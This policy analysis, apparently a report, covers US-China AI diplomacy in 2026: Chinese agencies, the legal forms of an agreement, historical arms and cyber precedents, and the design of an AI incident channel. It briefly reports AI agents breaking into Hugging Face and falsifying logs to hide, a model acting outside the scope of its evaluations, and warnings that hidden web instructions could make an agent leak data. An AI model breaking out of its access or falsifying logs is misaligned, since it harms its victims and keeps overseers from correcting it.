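Xi leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. The most senior leaders sit with him on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, and about two dozen belong to the wider Politburo. These leaders chair Party commissions that set policy for fields such as cyberspace or science. The Party holds the real power, while the State Council and its ministries run the government from day to day.

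China's leaders give direction and approval but leave most of the drafting to others. Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries and two somewhat stronger agencies, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). According to Sheehan, the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT's debut showed how far behind China was. The government never announced this role, and it is unclear how well the coordination works.

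| Body | Its part in AI | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | A party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| NDRC | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy | The State Council, with close ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Science ministry | Advises on the long-term course of AI, funds large projects | A party commission under Ding Xuexiang |
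| Industry ministry | Industrial uses, technical standards, some testing | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Foreign ministry | AI diplomacy, through its arms control department | The party's foreign affairs commission |
| Commerce ministry | China's own export controls | The State Council |
| Armed forces | Military uses | The party's military commission, under Xi |

China's armed forces answer to the Party, not the State Council, so a diplomat or a vice premier cannot promise how the Chinese military will use AI. Sheehan's list of the agencies at the 2024 Geneva talks includes no military body. Only Xi has authority over both the negotiators and the generals, so a Chinese promise about weapons has to come from him.

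### Why a vice premier for trade took over AI

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the Geneva talks as a mismatch between American technical experts, who came to discuss extreme risks, and Chinese foreign policy experts, who wanted Washington to lift export controls. This may slightly oversimplify the Chinese side, because the CAC, the NDRC and the science and industry ministries all took part. But the delegation's leader, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who managed relations with Washington.

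The trade channel took over in 2026. Liao Min, a vice finance minister, reportedly helped Bessent prepare the AI dialogue before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. His ministry has little to do with AI, but it is the natural counterpart of Bessent's Treasury. Trump and Xi then agreed to start a government dialogue, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He Lifeng led the Chinese side when the talks opened in New York in September.

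He Lifeng was an obvious choice once Trump had picked Bessent, since the two already negotiated on trade. He Lifeng also has more influence over AI than his economic portfolio suggests, because he used to run the NDRC and a protégé of his runs it now. The drawback is that Ding Xuexiang is the leader in charge of technology. Ding heads the science commission and, unlike He Lifeng, sits on the Standing Committee, according to The Wire China.

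### Do Chinese officials need a signal from Xi?

A Chinese official who discusses a sensitive technology with Americans takes a political risk. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, argues that public statements by the two leaders give such officials "top-cover". A stronger version of this argument holds that Xi will give that signal only when he is negotiating with an American of matching authority. If so, nobody below the White House could get the Chinese system to act.

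There is good evidence that Chinese officials need a signal from their leaders. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council staff, says the administration got a "cold shoulder" when it first pushed to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda. By his account, Beijing agreed when it saw little downside and noticed that other countries expected the two powers to lead. Official talks began only after the presidents had taken up the subject. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the New York negotiators as guided by the leaders' "important consensus". That is a stock phrase, but Chinese officials use it to show where their authority comes from.

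The claim about matching authority is weaker. Biden's White House had sufficient rank, but Beijing still hesitated, partly because it resented American chip controls. In autumn 2025, by contrast, Xi evidently raised AI cooperation without needing the American side to be interested first. He told Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI, and the American side did not acknowledge discussing it, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

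The level at which China is invited seems to affect whom it sends. It sent a vice minister of science to Britain's AI summit in 2023 but a vice premier to the Paris summit in 2025. Sheehan notes that Chinese leaders believed their invitation to the British summit came at the last minute, while France invited China early and at leader level. The shift in the summit's focus from safety towards the economy may also have contributed.

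A signal doesn't guarantee quick results either. After the May summit, Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks took place after about eighteen weeks, just before the next summit. Officials on both sides may have needed that summit as a second deadline.

### What the agencies do without Washington

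Chinese agencies have been much quicker to act at home. In March 2026 many Chinese users were installing OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI agent operate a computer. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, published a guide to using the tool safely, titled the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes how widely both warnings spread. The research firm Trivium China reported that in May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued opinions that lay the groundwork for rules on AI agents.

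The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) deals with foreign counterparts. In 2024, when the United States was about to host a new network of national AI safety institutes, foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need their own institute to be considered for membership, and Chinese experts lobbied for one. According to Sheehan, agencies argued for months over who would own it, then settled on an association of existing institutions under the NDRC. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, became its main public voice.

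None of these steps required the involvement of an American cabinet secretary. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, also dispute the common picture of Chinese AI policy as a top-down system with little room for anyone else. But China's leaders may well have approved some of the steps in private, and none of the agencies promised the United States anything. A signal seems necessary for commitments to Washington but much less so for safety work inside China.

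### Political content, cyberattacks and runaway agents

China's first AI rules dealt with what the public could see and read. Kyle Chan's *China is scared of AI* (2026) lists the worries behind them: deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give the wrong answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and unrest that could threaten the Party. Developers must register most new public-facing models with the government and put them through a series of tests before release. They must also label AI-generated content. Rules completed in April 2026 cover chatbots that imitate people, because officials worry about addiction and harm to children.

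China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes separate measures for particular technologies, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and complete AI laws that exist only as scholars' drafts. A new safety requirement might be easier to impose in China than in the United States because models must already pass the regulator's review, though so far the regulator has mainly checked for political content.

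Cyberattacks became a larger concern in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. The head of China's main security agency later issued a rare warning that adversaries could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, citing new OpenAI and Anthropic models. An American security company also built, but did not release, an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users.

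Concern about runaway agents rose after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Chinese state media covered the attack widely, and a senior CAC official later cited the American breakouts in a warning about "extreme loss of control". Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) also includes a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, among those that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations.

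Chinese standards bodies are working on standards for AI agents too. A report of about 90 pages proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report deals mostly with everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

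Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* cites two figures from Concordia AI's 2026 report on AI safety in China that help show how far this concern has reached the companies. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results with any of their releases over the past year. The second figure is better evidence, because a developer needed just one such release to count, while the growth in papers may partly reflect growth in AI research as a whole. Sheehan suggests that Chinese companies do less voluntary testing for extreme risks because complying with government rules already keeps them busy.

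CnAISDA has limited means to change this. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It mainly represented China in discussions abroad. Some of its members do serious work, above all the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models for extreme risks with methods similar to American and British ones. The association also relaunched company safety commitments that 17 Chinese developers had signed in December 2024. DeepSeek, one of the best-known original signatories, was missing from the second round.

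### Does Beijing think loss of control is near?

Chan argues that Chinese leaders see losing control of AI as a distant danger. American companies expect AI systems to start improving themselves rapidly, perhaps soon, and fear losing control of the process. Chinese companies are also working on self-improving AI, but they believe rapid self-improvement is a long way off because they have less compute and are progressing more slowly. Chinese policymakers appear to agree and focus on supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank supports Chan's argument. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report acknowledged that very general AI might escape control but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

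The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, sees more ambition in Beijing, arguing that the party-state now regards general AI as both attainable and necessary. It quotes the head of Alibaba calling general AI "a certainty". This doesn't really contradict Chan, because a government can want general AI and still think losing control of it is a remote problem.

Xi's own statements have shifted somewhat from catching up in AI towards keeping it under control. In April 2025 he told a Politburo study session that China must "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies. Tarun Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, quotes the remark to the US Senate as a rare admission of weakness. Xi also called for early warning and emergency response systems at that session, but catching up was the main theme. In July 2026 he attended China's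 largest AI conference for the first time, where he spoke of the risk of "loss of control" and said the world must keep AI "always under human control". He repeated that phrase beside Trump in September and used a similar one in Shenzhen.

The regulator moved in the same direction that autumn. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported on 10 September that the CAC had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. On 23 September the newsletter covered a third version of the government-backed AI safety framework. A year earlier, people involved in such work had told Sheehan that these issues were on the agenda, but that they themselves did not yet know what to think of them.

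Chan accepts that concern is rising but calls the signs limited. One reading that fits the evidence is that Chinese officials now take escaped AI agents seriously as a present security problem but still doubt that AI will soon improve itself beyond anyone's control. Concern about escaped agents is enough reason to want an incident channel, but officials who doubt that AI will soon become uncontrollable have much less reason to slow their own companies down.

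### Containment and its mirror image

Many Chinese officials and scholars suspect that American safety proposals are a way to hold China back. Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account with ties to state television, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanges on incidents and testing but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". In July Xi called for human control of AI and also warned against "overstretching the national security concept". Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds.

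The suspicion has some basis. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, although the academy belongs to the new safety association. Some Americans who worry most about AI also want to keep China behind. Chhabra, who led the American side in Geneva and now heads national security work at Anthropic, told the Senate that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" and that chips were the best way to do it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. An account from Fudan University notes that on 14 May 2026, as Trump and Xi were meeting, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to catch up.

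American safety concerns may still be sincere, since a person can believe both that AI is dangerous and that China should not lead in it. But even a Chinese official who thinks the Americans are sincere could conclude that their safety proposals would leave China behind.

American sceptics have a similar fear. Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that Washington should combine narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls. Others fear that China would prolong negotiations while its companies caught up, or would sign a text whose key words it understands differently. Kimmel, who favours talks, concedes that "secure and controllable" AI can mean technology that protects its users or technology that is free of foreign threats. The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media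 and propaganda, calls parts of the Chinese idea of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies" because they put the Party's political goals first.

The fear that China would exploit an American slowdown is well founded even if Beijing is honest, because Chinese companies could narrow the gap by continuing their work. A warning about an escaped agent would give China little obvious advantage beyond whatever the message revealed about American systems.

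Still, experience has made many American negotiators doubtful. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible AI topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks were more hopeful on nearly every topic. Both groups were small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so the result is only suggestive.

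### Talks that China suspended over Taiwan

A dispute over an unrelated issue can stop a dialogue that depends on approval from top leaders. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. In response, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and illegal migration. Biden had no power to forbid the visit, since the speaker does not work for the president. Climate talks resumed after he met Xi in Bali that November, but the military and drug talks did not resume until the Woodside summit a year later.

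China suspended talks again in 2024. On 17 July, two months after the AI talks in Geneva, the foreign ministry announced that it had halted talks on arms control and nonproliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. The ministry's arms control department led that round for China and now coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

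Xi and Biden still agreed on a principle in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons that November, although the officials who would normally work out its details were not meeting. Moving AI down to the working level would not have helped, because China had suspended the working-level talks.

The trade channel may be safer. China's countermeasures in 2022 did not include suspending trade talks, and in November 2026 Xi met Trump three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. But trade has its own crises, and Chinese officers have left American calls unanswered during a military crisis. Neither government is known to have promised to keep the incident channel open during a dispute over Taiwan.

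## The legal form of an agreement and whether it lasts

A promise to keep the incident channel open during a crisis could go into a treaty, a short agreement between the two governments, or a line in each government's press release. The choice determines who in Washington has to agree and how long that takes, but it has less effect than one might expect on how long the promise lasts.

### Five forms

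In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. American lawyers usually reserve the word for agreements that two-thirds of the Senate has approved, and call other binding agreements executive agreements. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) cites estimates that executive agreements make up more than 90 per cent of the total. Congress authorises some of them by ordinary law, and others rest on the president's own constitutional powers. The president can also make a political commitment, which is not legally binding, or announce what his government will do and invite the other side to do the same.

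| Form | Who must consent in the US | Time needed | How it ends | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Months to decades | Usually by notice; presidents have given it alone | Lasting limits on development |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority of both houses | Months | By notice | Limits that need new American laws or money |
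| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | President | Weeks to months | By notice from the president | Incident warnings, sharing test methods |
| Political commitment | President | Days to months | One side stops | Human control of weapons, a first version of the incident channel |
| Parallel unilateral steps | President, or Congress by law | Days to months | Each side reverses its own step | Testing rules at home, short pauses |

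Trump could hardly get an AI treaty through the next Senate without broad Democratic support. The November election gave Democrats at least 54 of the 100 seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Even if every Republican voted for a treaty, Trump would need at least 21 Democrats to reach the required two-thirds majority. Ratification can also be very slow. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, about eight months after Obama signed it in 2010, but the United States took forty years to ratify the Genocide Convention of 1948.

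A treaty doesn't reliably bind later presidents. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw the case out without deciding whether he needed their consent. George W. Bush left a missile defence treaty in 2002 and Trump left one on medium-range missiles in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. But a treaty is evidence of support in both parties, which makes it less likely that the next president will want to leave.

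Many treaties do not change American law by themselves, so courts will not enforce them until Congress passes another law. A treaty that limited AI development, for example by capping the compute a company may use, would probably need such a law. An agreement approved by both houses could cover the international commitment and the domestic rules together.

An incident channel would be much easier to set up legally. In recent years the State Department has relied on the president's constitutional powers alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for a joint investment fund there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). A binding agreement to exchange warnings with China seems modest by comparison. The courts have never set clear limits on this power, but few people would have both a reason and the legal standing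 to challenge such an agreement.

The legal form matters less on the Chinese side. The standing committee of China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but it follows the Party leadership, so Xi faces no obstacle like the US Senate's two-thirds vote.

### What Congress can require

A 1961 law, 22 U.S.C. 2573, limits the president's choice of form. It bars the government from taking steps that "obligate" the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or further legislation. The Senate has gone further, declaring when it approved several arms control treaties that it would consider such agreements only as treaties.

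It is unclear how much of AI the law covers. It would probably cover a binding ban on a type of autonomous weapon if the ban had a real military effect. It might not cover a cap on training commercial models, because a chatbot is not obviously an armament, although the armed forces could use the same model. The word "obligate" also excludes political commitments, which create no legal obligation, so a president could make quite extensive political commitments to Xi without triggering the law.

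Congress has tried to close part of that gap by requiring disclosure of such promises. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the executive agreements it had concluded. Since an amendment took effect in 2023, the department must also send the texts of non-binding instruments that could have a significant effect on foreign policy. It must do this every month, explain the legal authority for each, and later publish most of them.

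The chair or the most senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can bring another non-binding instrument under the Act by writing to the secretary of state. The Senate committee's leading Democrat used this power in April 2025 to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador about detaining deportees, and the State Department sent it. Democrats will chair both committees from January 2027, but they already have this power as the minority.

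Two gaps in the Act affect the AI talks. It exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, although the State Department reported a multilateral understanding on military AI. It also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no clear rule for non-binding ones. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to clarify this. Reporting has also been patchy. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office told the State Department to make its reports more timely and complete, and in August a federal judge let the publisher of Lawfare go ahead with a lawsuit over late and missing texts.

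Congress can also refuse to pay for talks, as it tried with the 2011 ban on scientific dealings with China. The November elections make new bans more likely but don't remove the president's veto. Trump has vowed to veto Democratic legislation, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. The roughly 255 Democrats in the next House will be about 35 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A spending ban therefore has the best chance of becoming law as part of a large bill he wants to sign.

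### Chip controls in the defence bill

Lawmakers are using a large bill of this kind to write chip controls into law. Until now, presidents have mostly set these controls through Commerce Department rules, which a successor can rewrite. Under Biden, Commerce normally refused to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Trump reversed that policy in December 2025 (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*).

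Three bills would leave presidents less room to do this:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also deals with Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
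- The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, first through negotiations with allies and then through American controls on their companies.

None of the three bills was law by early December. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put all three into the final version of the annual defence bill. Both houses still have to pass it, but they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed. This time the administration has worked with lawmakers on the text without endorsing the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

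The bills matter for AI safety because chips are among the most valuable things Washington could offer Beijing. Trump says he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the ban would mostly commit him to his own policy. But he could no longer trade those chips for a safety concession without Congress's approval. If he signs the bill in December, the 18-month ban would last until about June 2028, which is most of the rest of his term.

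The original House version of the AI Overwatch Act gave Congress 30 days to block individual export licences, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. But to block one, Congress would need to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never stopped a sale this way.

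A former congressman who opposes the bills warns in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that such laws can backfire. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China's rocket programme. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised the fact. Congress did not give the president back the power to relax the rule until January 2013, which shows that a law can outlast several presidents even when it is doing damage.

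Congress could also legislate the US side of some parallel steps. The FRONTIER Act, a draft House bill with sponsors from both parties, would set federal safety standards for powerful models. If China kept comparable rules, the two countries would have similar safeguards without negotiating them.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

President George H. W. Bush made the best-known use of parallel steps. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and American officials began to worry about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country fell apart. A treaty would have been too slow, since the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush had just signed had taken nine years, so his staff prepared an alternative in about three weeks.

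On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines in normal times. He asked Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them for Russia in January 1992. The two sides took thousands of weapons out of service. The 1961 law did not prevent the American cuts, because Bush had promised them without binding the country to make them.

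Neither side could inspect the other's work. American officials later complained that Russia had not entirely kept its promises, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. Outsiders still don't know exactly how many of these weapons Russia has.

Bush's offer also required the United States to give up unusually little. Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so many of the short-range weapons in Europe no longer had a sensible target, and the US Navy wanted to get rid of its own. The equivalent for AI would be ending a risky practice that both countries already want to stop, such as testing hacking agents on systems connected to the open internet. The initiatives are much weaker evidence that parallel steps could slow the development of frontier models, because both governments want that development to continue.

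### SALT II and the Iran deal

Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and that limit was supposed to fall later. The Senate was still considering the treaty when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter then asked the Senate to postpone its vote, which it never held.

Ronald Reagan had called the SALT II treaty "fatally flawed" when he ran against Carter, but he largely kept to it as president. In 1982 he said the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had an older missile submarine dismantled to keep a new one from putting the country over a treaty limit. He gave up the policy in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits that November, more than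 seven years after the signing.

Reagan probably complied because the limits kept the Soviets from adding warheads to their largest missiles, which they could have done quickly. Both countries could also count most launchers by satellite, so each would have noticed a large breach. An AI agreement would be harder to sustain this way, because a data centre looks much the same from above whatever model it is training.

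The Iran nuclear deal had better verification but did not last as long. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers, including China, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Nobody signed the text, and the State Department called its contents political commitments. Obama could not have found 67 votes in the Senate for a treaty. In March that year, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

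Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, and Iran began to exceed them only about a year after the withdrawal. Verification worked, but it did not keep the United States in a deal that its president disliked.

Obama made the Iran nuclear deal a political commitment because so many in Congress opposed it, and the same opposition made it easy for Trump to abandon. The deal's legal form alone therefore doesn't explain why it didn't last. In June 2026 the Trump administration signed its own memorandum with Iran, which the State Department also treats as non-binding.

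Chinese officials might learn from the Iran nuclear deal to be wary of making lasting concessions first. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed thousands of centrifuges before it got the main sanctions relief, which Washington could reverse with a few orders. China would run a similar risk if it gave up something lasting in exchange for chip licences. Exchanging warnings is safer, since each side can stop when the other does.

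### The Obama–Xi cyber agreement of 2015

The closest precedent for the 2026 talks is Xi's promise to Obama about hacking. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies such as Westinghouse and US Steel. China denied the charges and suspended a working group on cyber issues.

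In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed financial sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets. At the end of August, about four weeks before Xi's state visit, The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi quickly sent Meng Jianzhu, the Party's security chief, to Washington for several days of talks. Chinese police also reportedly arrested some hackers the Americans had identified.

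The two presidents announced the agreement on 25 September. They promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. They also set up regular talks between ministers on cybercrime and a hotline for problems with requests for help. Like the AI understandings of 2026, the agreement was a political commitment that each government published in its own summary of a summit. It did not cover ordinary spying, which was an important omission because Americans had recently learned that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a government agency.

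Xi could accept the wording fairly easily because he was promising that China would not steal secrets for its companies, which it had always denied doing.

FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known evidence about the result in June 2016. It had tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese state interests. In February 2013 it counted more than 60 networks that these groups had broken into, but in May 2016 fewer than 10. The count covered companies and other organisations in the United States and 25 other countries.

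That is a huge fall, but it began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. Several explanations compete:

- **American pressure.** The decline started around the time of the indictments, and the threat of sanctions may have kept it going.
- **Xi's reforms.** Xi was tightening his control of the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients. A reorganisation at the end of 2015 also moved the military's cyber units under a new command.
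- **Better hiding.** FireEye could count only the intrusions it found. It thought the remaining hackers had become more focused and were still successful.
- **Exposure.** Security companies had published detailed reports on Chinese hacking groups, which may have forced some of them to stop and rebuild their tools.

FireEye pointed to a mixture of Chinese reforms, public exposure and American action. The decline began before the agreement, so the agreement can't have caused the early drop, but it may well have helped to keep the numbers low afterwards. The theft didn't stop entirely. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the agreement was announced.

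The promise weakened over the next few years. The Trump administration and China reaffirmed it in October 2017, but by then security researchers had described a large campaign in which a Chinese group broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was clearly violating the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two members of the group, said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and accused China of breaking its 2015 promise.

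The trade war gave Beijing less reason to please Washington, and many people blame it, but it can't be the whole explanation because the campaign was under way before Trump imposed his main tariffs in 2018. The hacking may simply have passed from soldiers to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers are better hidden. If so, part of the decline was a pause while one agency took over from another. Even if the agreement caused the whole decline, it worked well for only two or three years.

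Obama's contribution was the threat of sanctions, which neither FireEye nor a mid-level diplomat could have made. Bessent has no obvious equivalent for the incident channel, since nobody has proposed to punish China for failing to report an accident. It would also be harder to tell whether the channel was working, because outsiders cannot count AI incidents that a government keeps secret the way FireEye could count break-ins at its customers.

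### The 2026 understandings after Trump

The September agreements on a standing dialogue and an incident channel appear to be political commitments, since neither government has released a signed text. The Straits Times reports only that the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" the channel. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is weaker still. It is unwritten, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

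Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and his successor could drop these arrangements without notice or keep them, as Reagan kept to most of SALT II. Much will depend on whether the channel has proved useful by then. If officials have used it to clear up a real incident, even a president who dislikes China would have a reason to keep it.

Trump treats the relationship as personal. He told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that frequent summits are worthwhile if they produce institutions that can handle most disputes without the two presidents.

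Turning the channel into a short executive agreement would be an easy step in that direction. Trump would not need a vote in Congress, and the State Department would have to send lawmakers the text. A later president could still cancel the agreement, but would have to decide to do so. The Geneva talks of 2024 ended without such a decision, because neither government arranged a second round.

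## How a warning channel for AI incidents would work

Washington and Beijing each gave the incident channel one sentence in their September summaries. Neither summary specifies which offices would be involved, which events would be reported, what a message would contain or when the line would open. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, US officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That is a fairly high threshold, and it is unclear whether China accepted it.

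China's Commerce Ministry counted the channel among the results of the trade talks, according to a statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. If the channel remains part of the trade talks, those answering in China may be trade officials with no training in AI.

The two governments have published almost nothing about the design since. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained what would happen after an alert. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance", so an international body is unlikely to run the channel.

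A company that noticed an AI incident would tell its own government. Officials would then decide whether the other country needed to know and, if so, send a message and wait for an answer. In the worst cases, the presidents would talk. Much of what could go wrong would happen before officials had anything to send.

### Noticing the incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were, and OpenAI had not realised where they had gone. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the records engineers use to reconstruct what a system has done. If agents can tamper with their developer's logs, the developer may not learn that they have escaped until the victim reports it.

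The channel should carry questions as well as admissions, because admissions alone would have been useless in that first week. A government whose hospitals are under attack could ask whether the other side knows of a runaway agent, and send technical traces such as the network addresses the attacker used.

### Reporting it at home

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has part of such a system.

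| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
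| China, in force since November 2025 | Operators of computer networks | The cyberspace regulator or, for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could probably dispute whether the falsified logs in July met that description. The state may pass reports on to the federal government but doesn't have to.

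China's rules set much shorter deadlines, but the duty to report falls mainly on the victim, because the rules cover attacks and failures that harm a network. A Chinese laboratory whose agent broke into a foreign server might have nothing to report if its own systems were fine. The short deadlines also apply only to incidents above a certain severity, which for leaked personal data means at least a million people affected.

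Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a large Chinese hospital. The Chinese government would probably know about the attack within hours but not where it came from. The agent's American developer might know, if it had noticed, but could have up to 15 days to tell a California state office. The first message on the channel would most likely be a question from China about the attack's source that nobody in Washington could answer.

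### Deciding whether to tell the other side

The experts who spoke to VOA would set different thresholds for a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that closes a hospital. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks.

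Triolo's trigger would catch problems early. It could also produce too many messages as agents become more common, and Beijing would learn something about an American company's mistakes from each one, or Washington about a Chinese company's. Chan's trigger would produce fewer messages but could miss a dangerous case. For example, an agent might spend a month inside a power company's network without breaking anything, and that would look like preparation for war to the country that found it. Sisson's distinction matters a great deal for how a government should respond, but officials often won't know the cause when they have to decide whether to send a warning.

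The channel may work better with two reporting thresholds than with one. Technical staff could exchange routine notices about minor intrusions, while a much shorter list of events would require an alert to senior officials.

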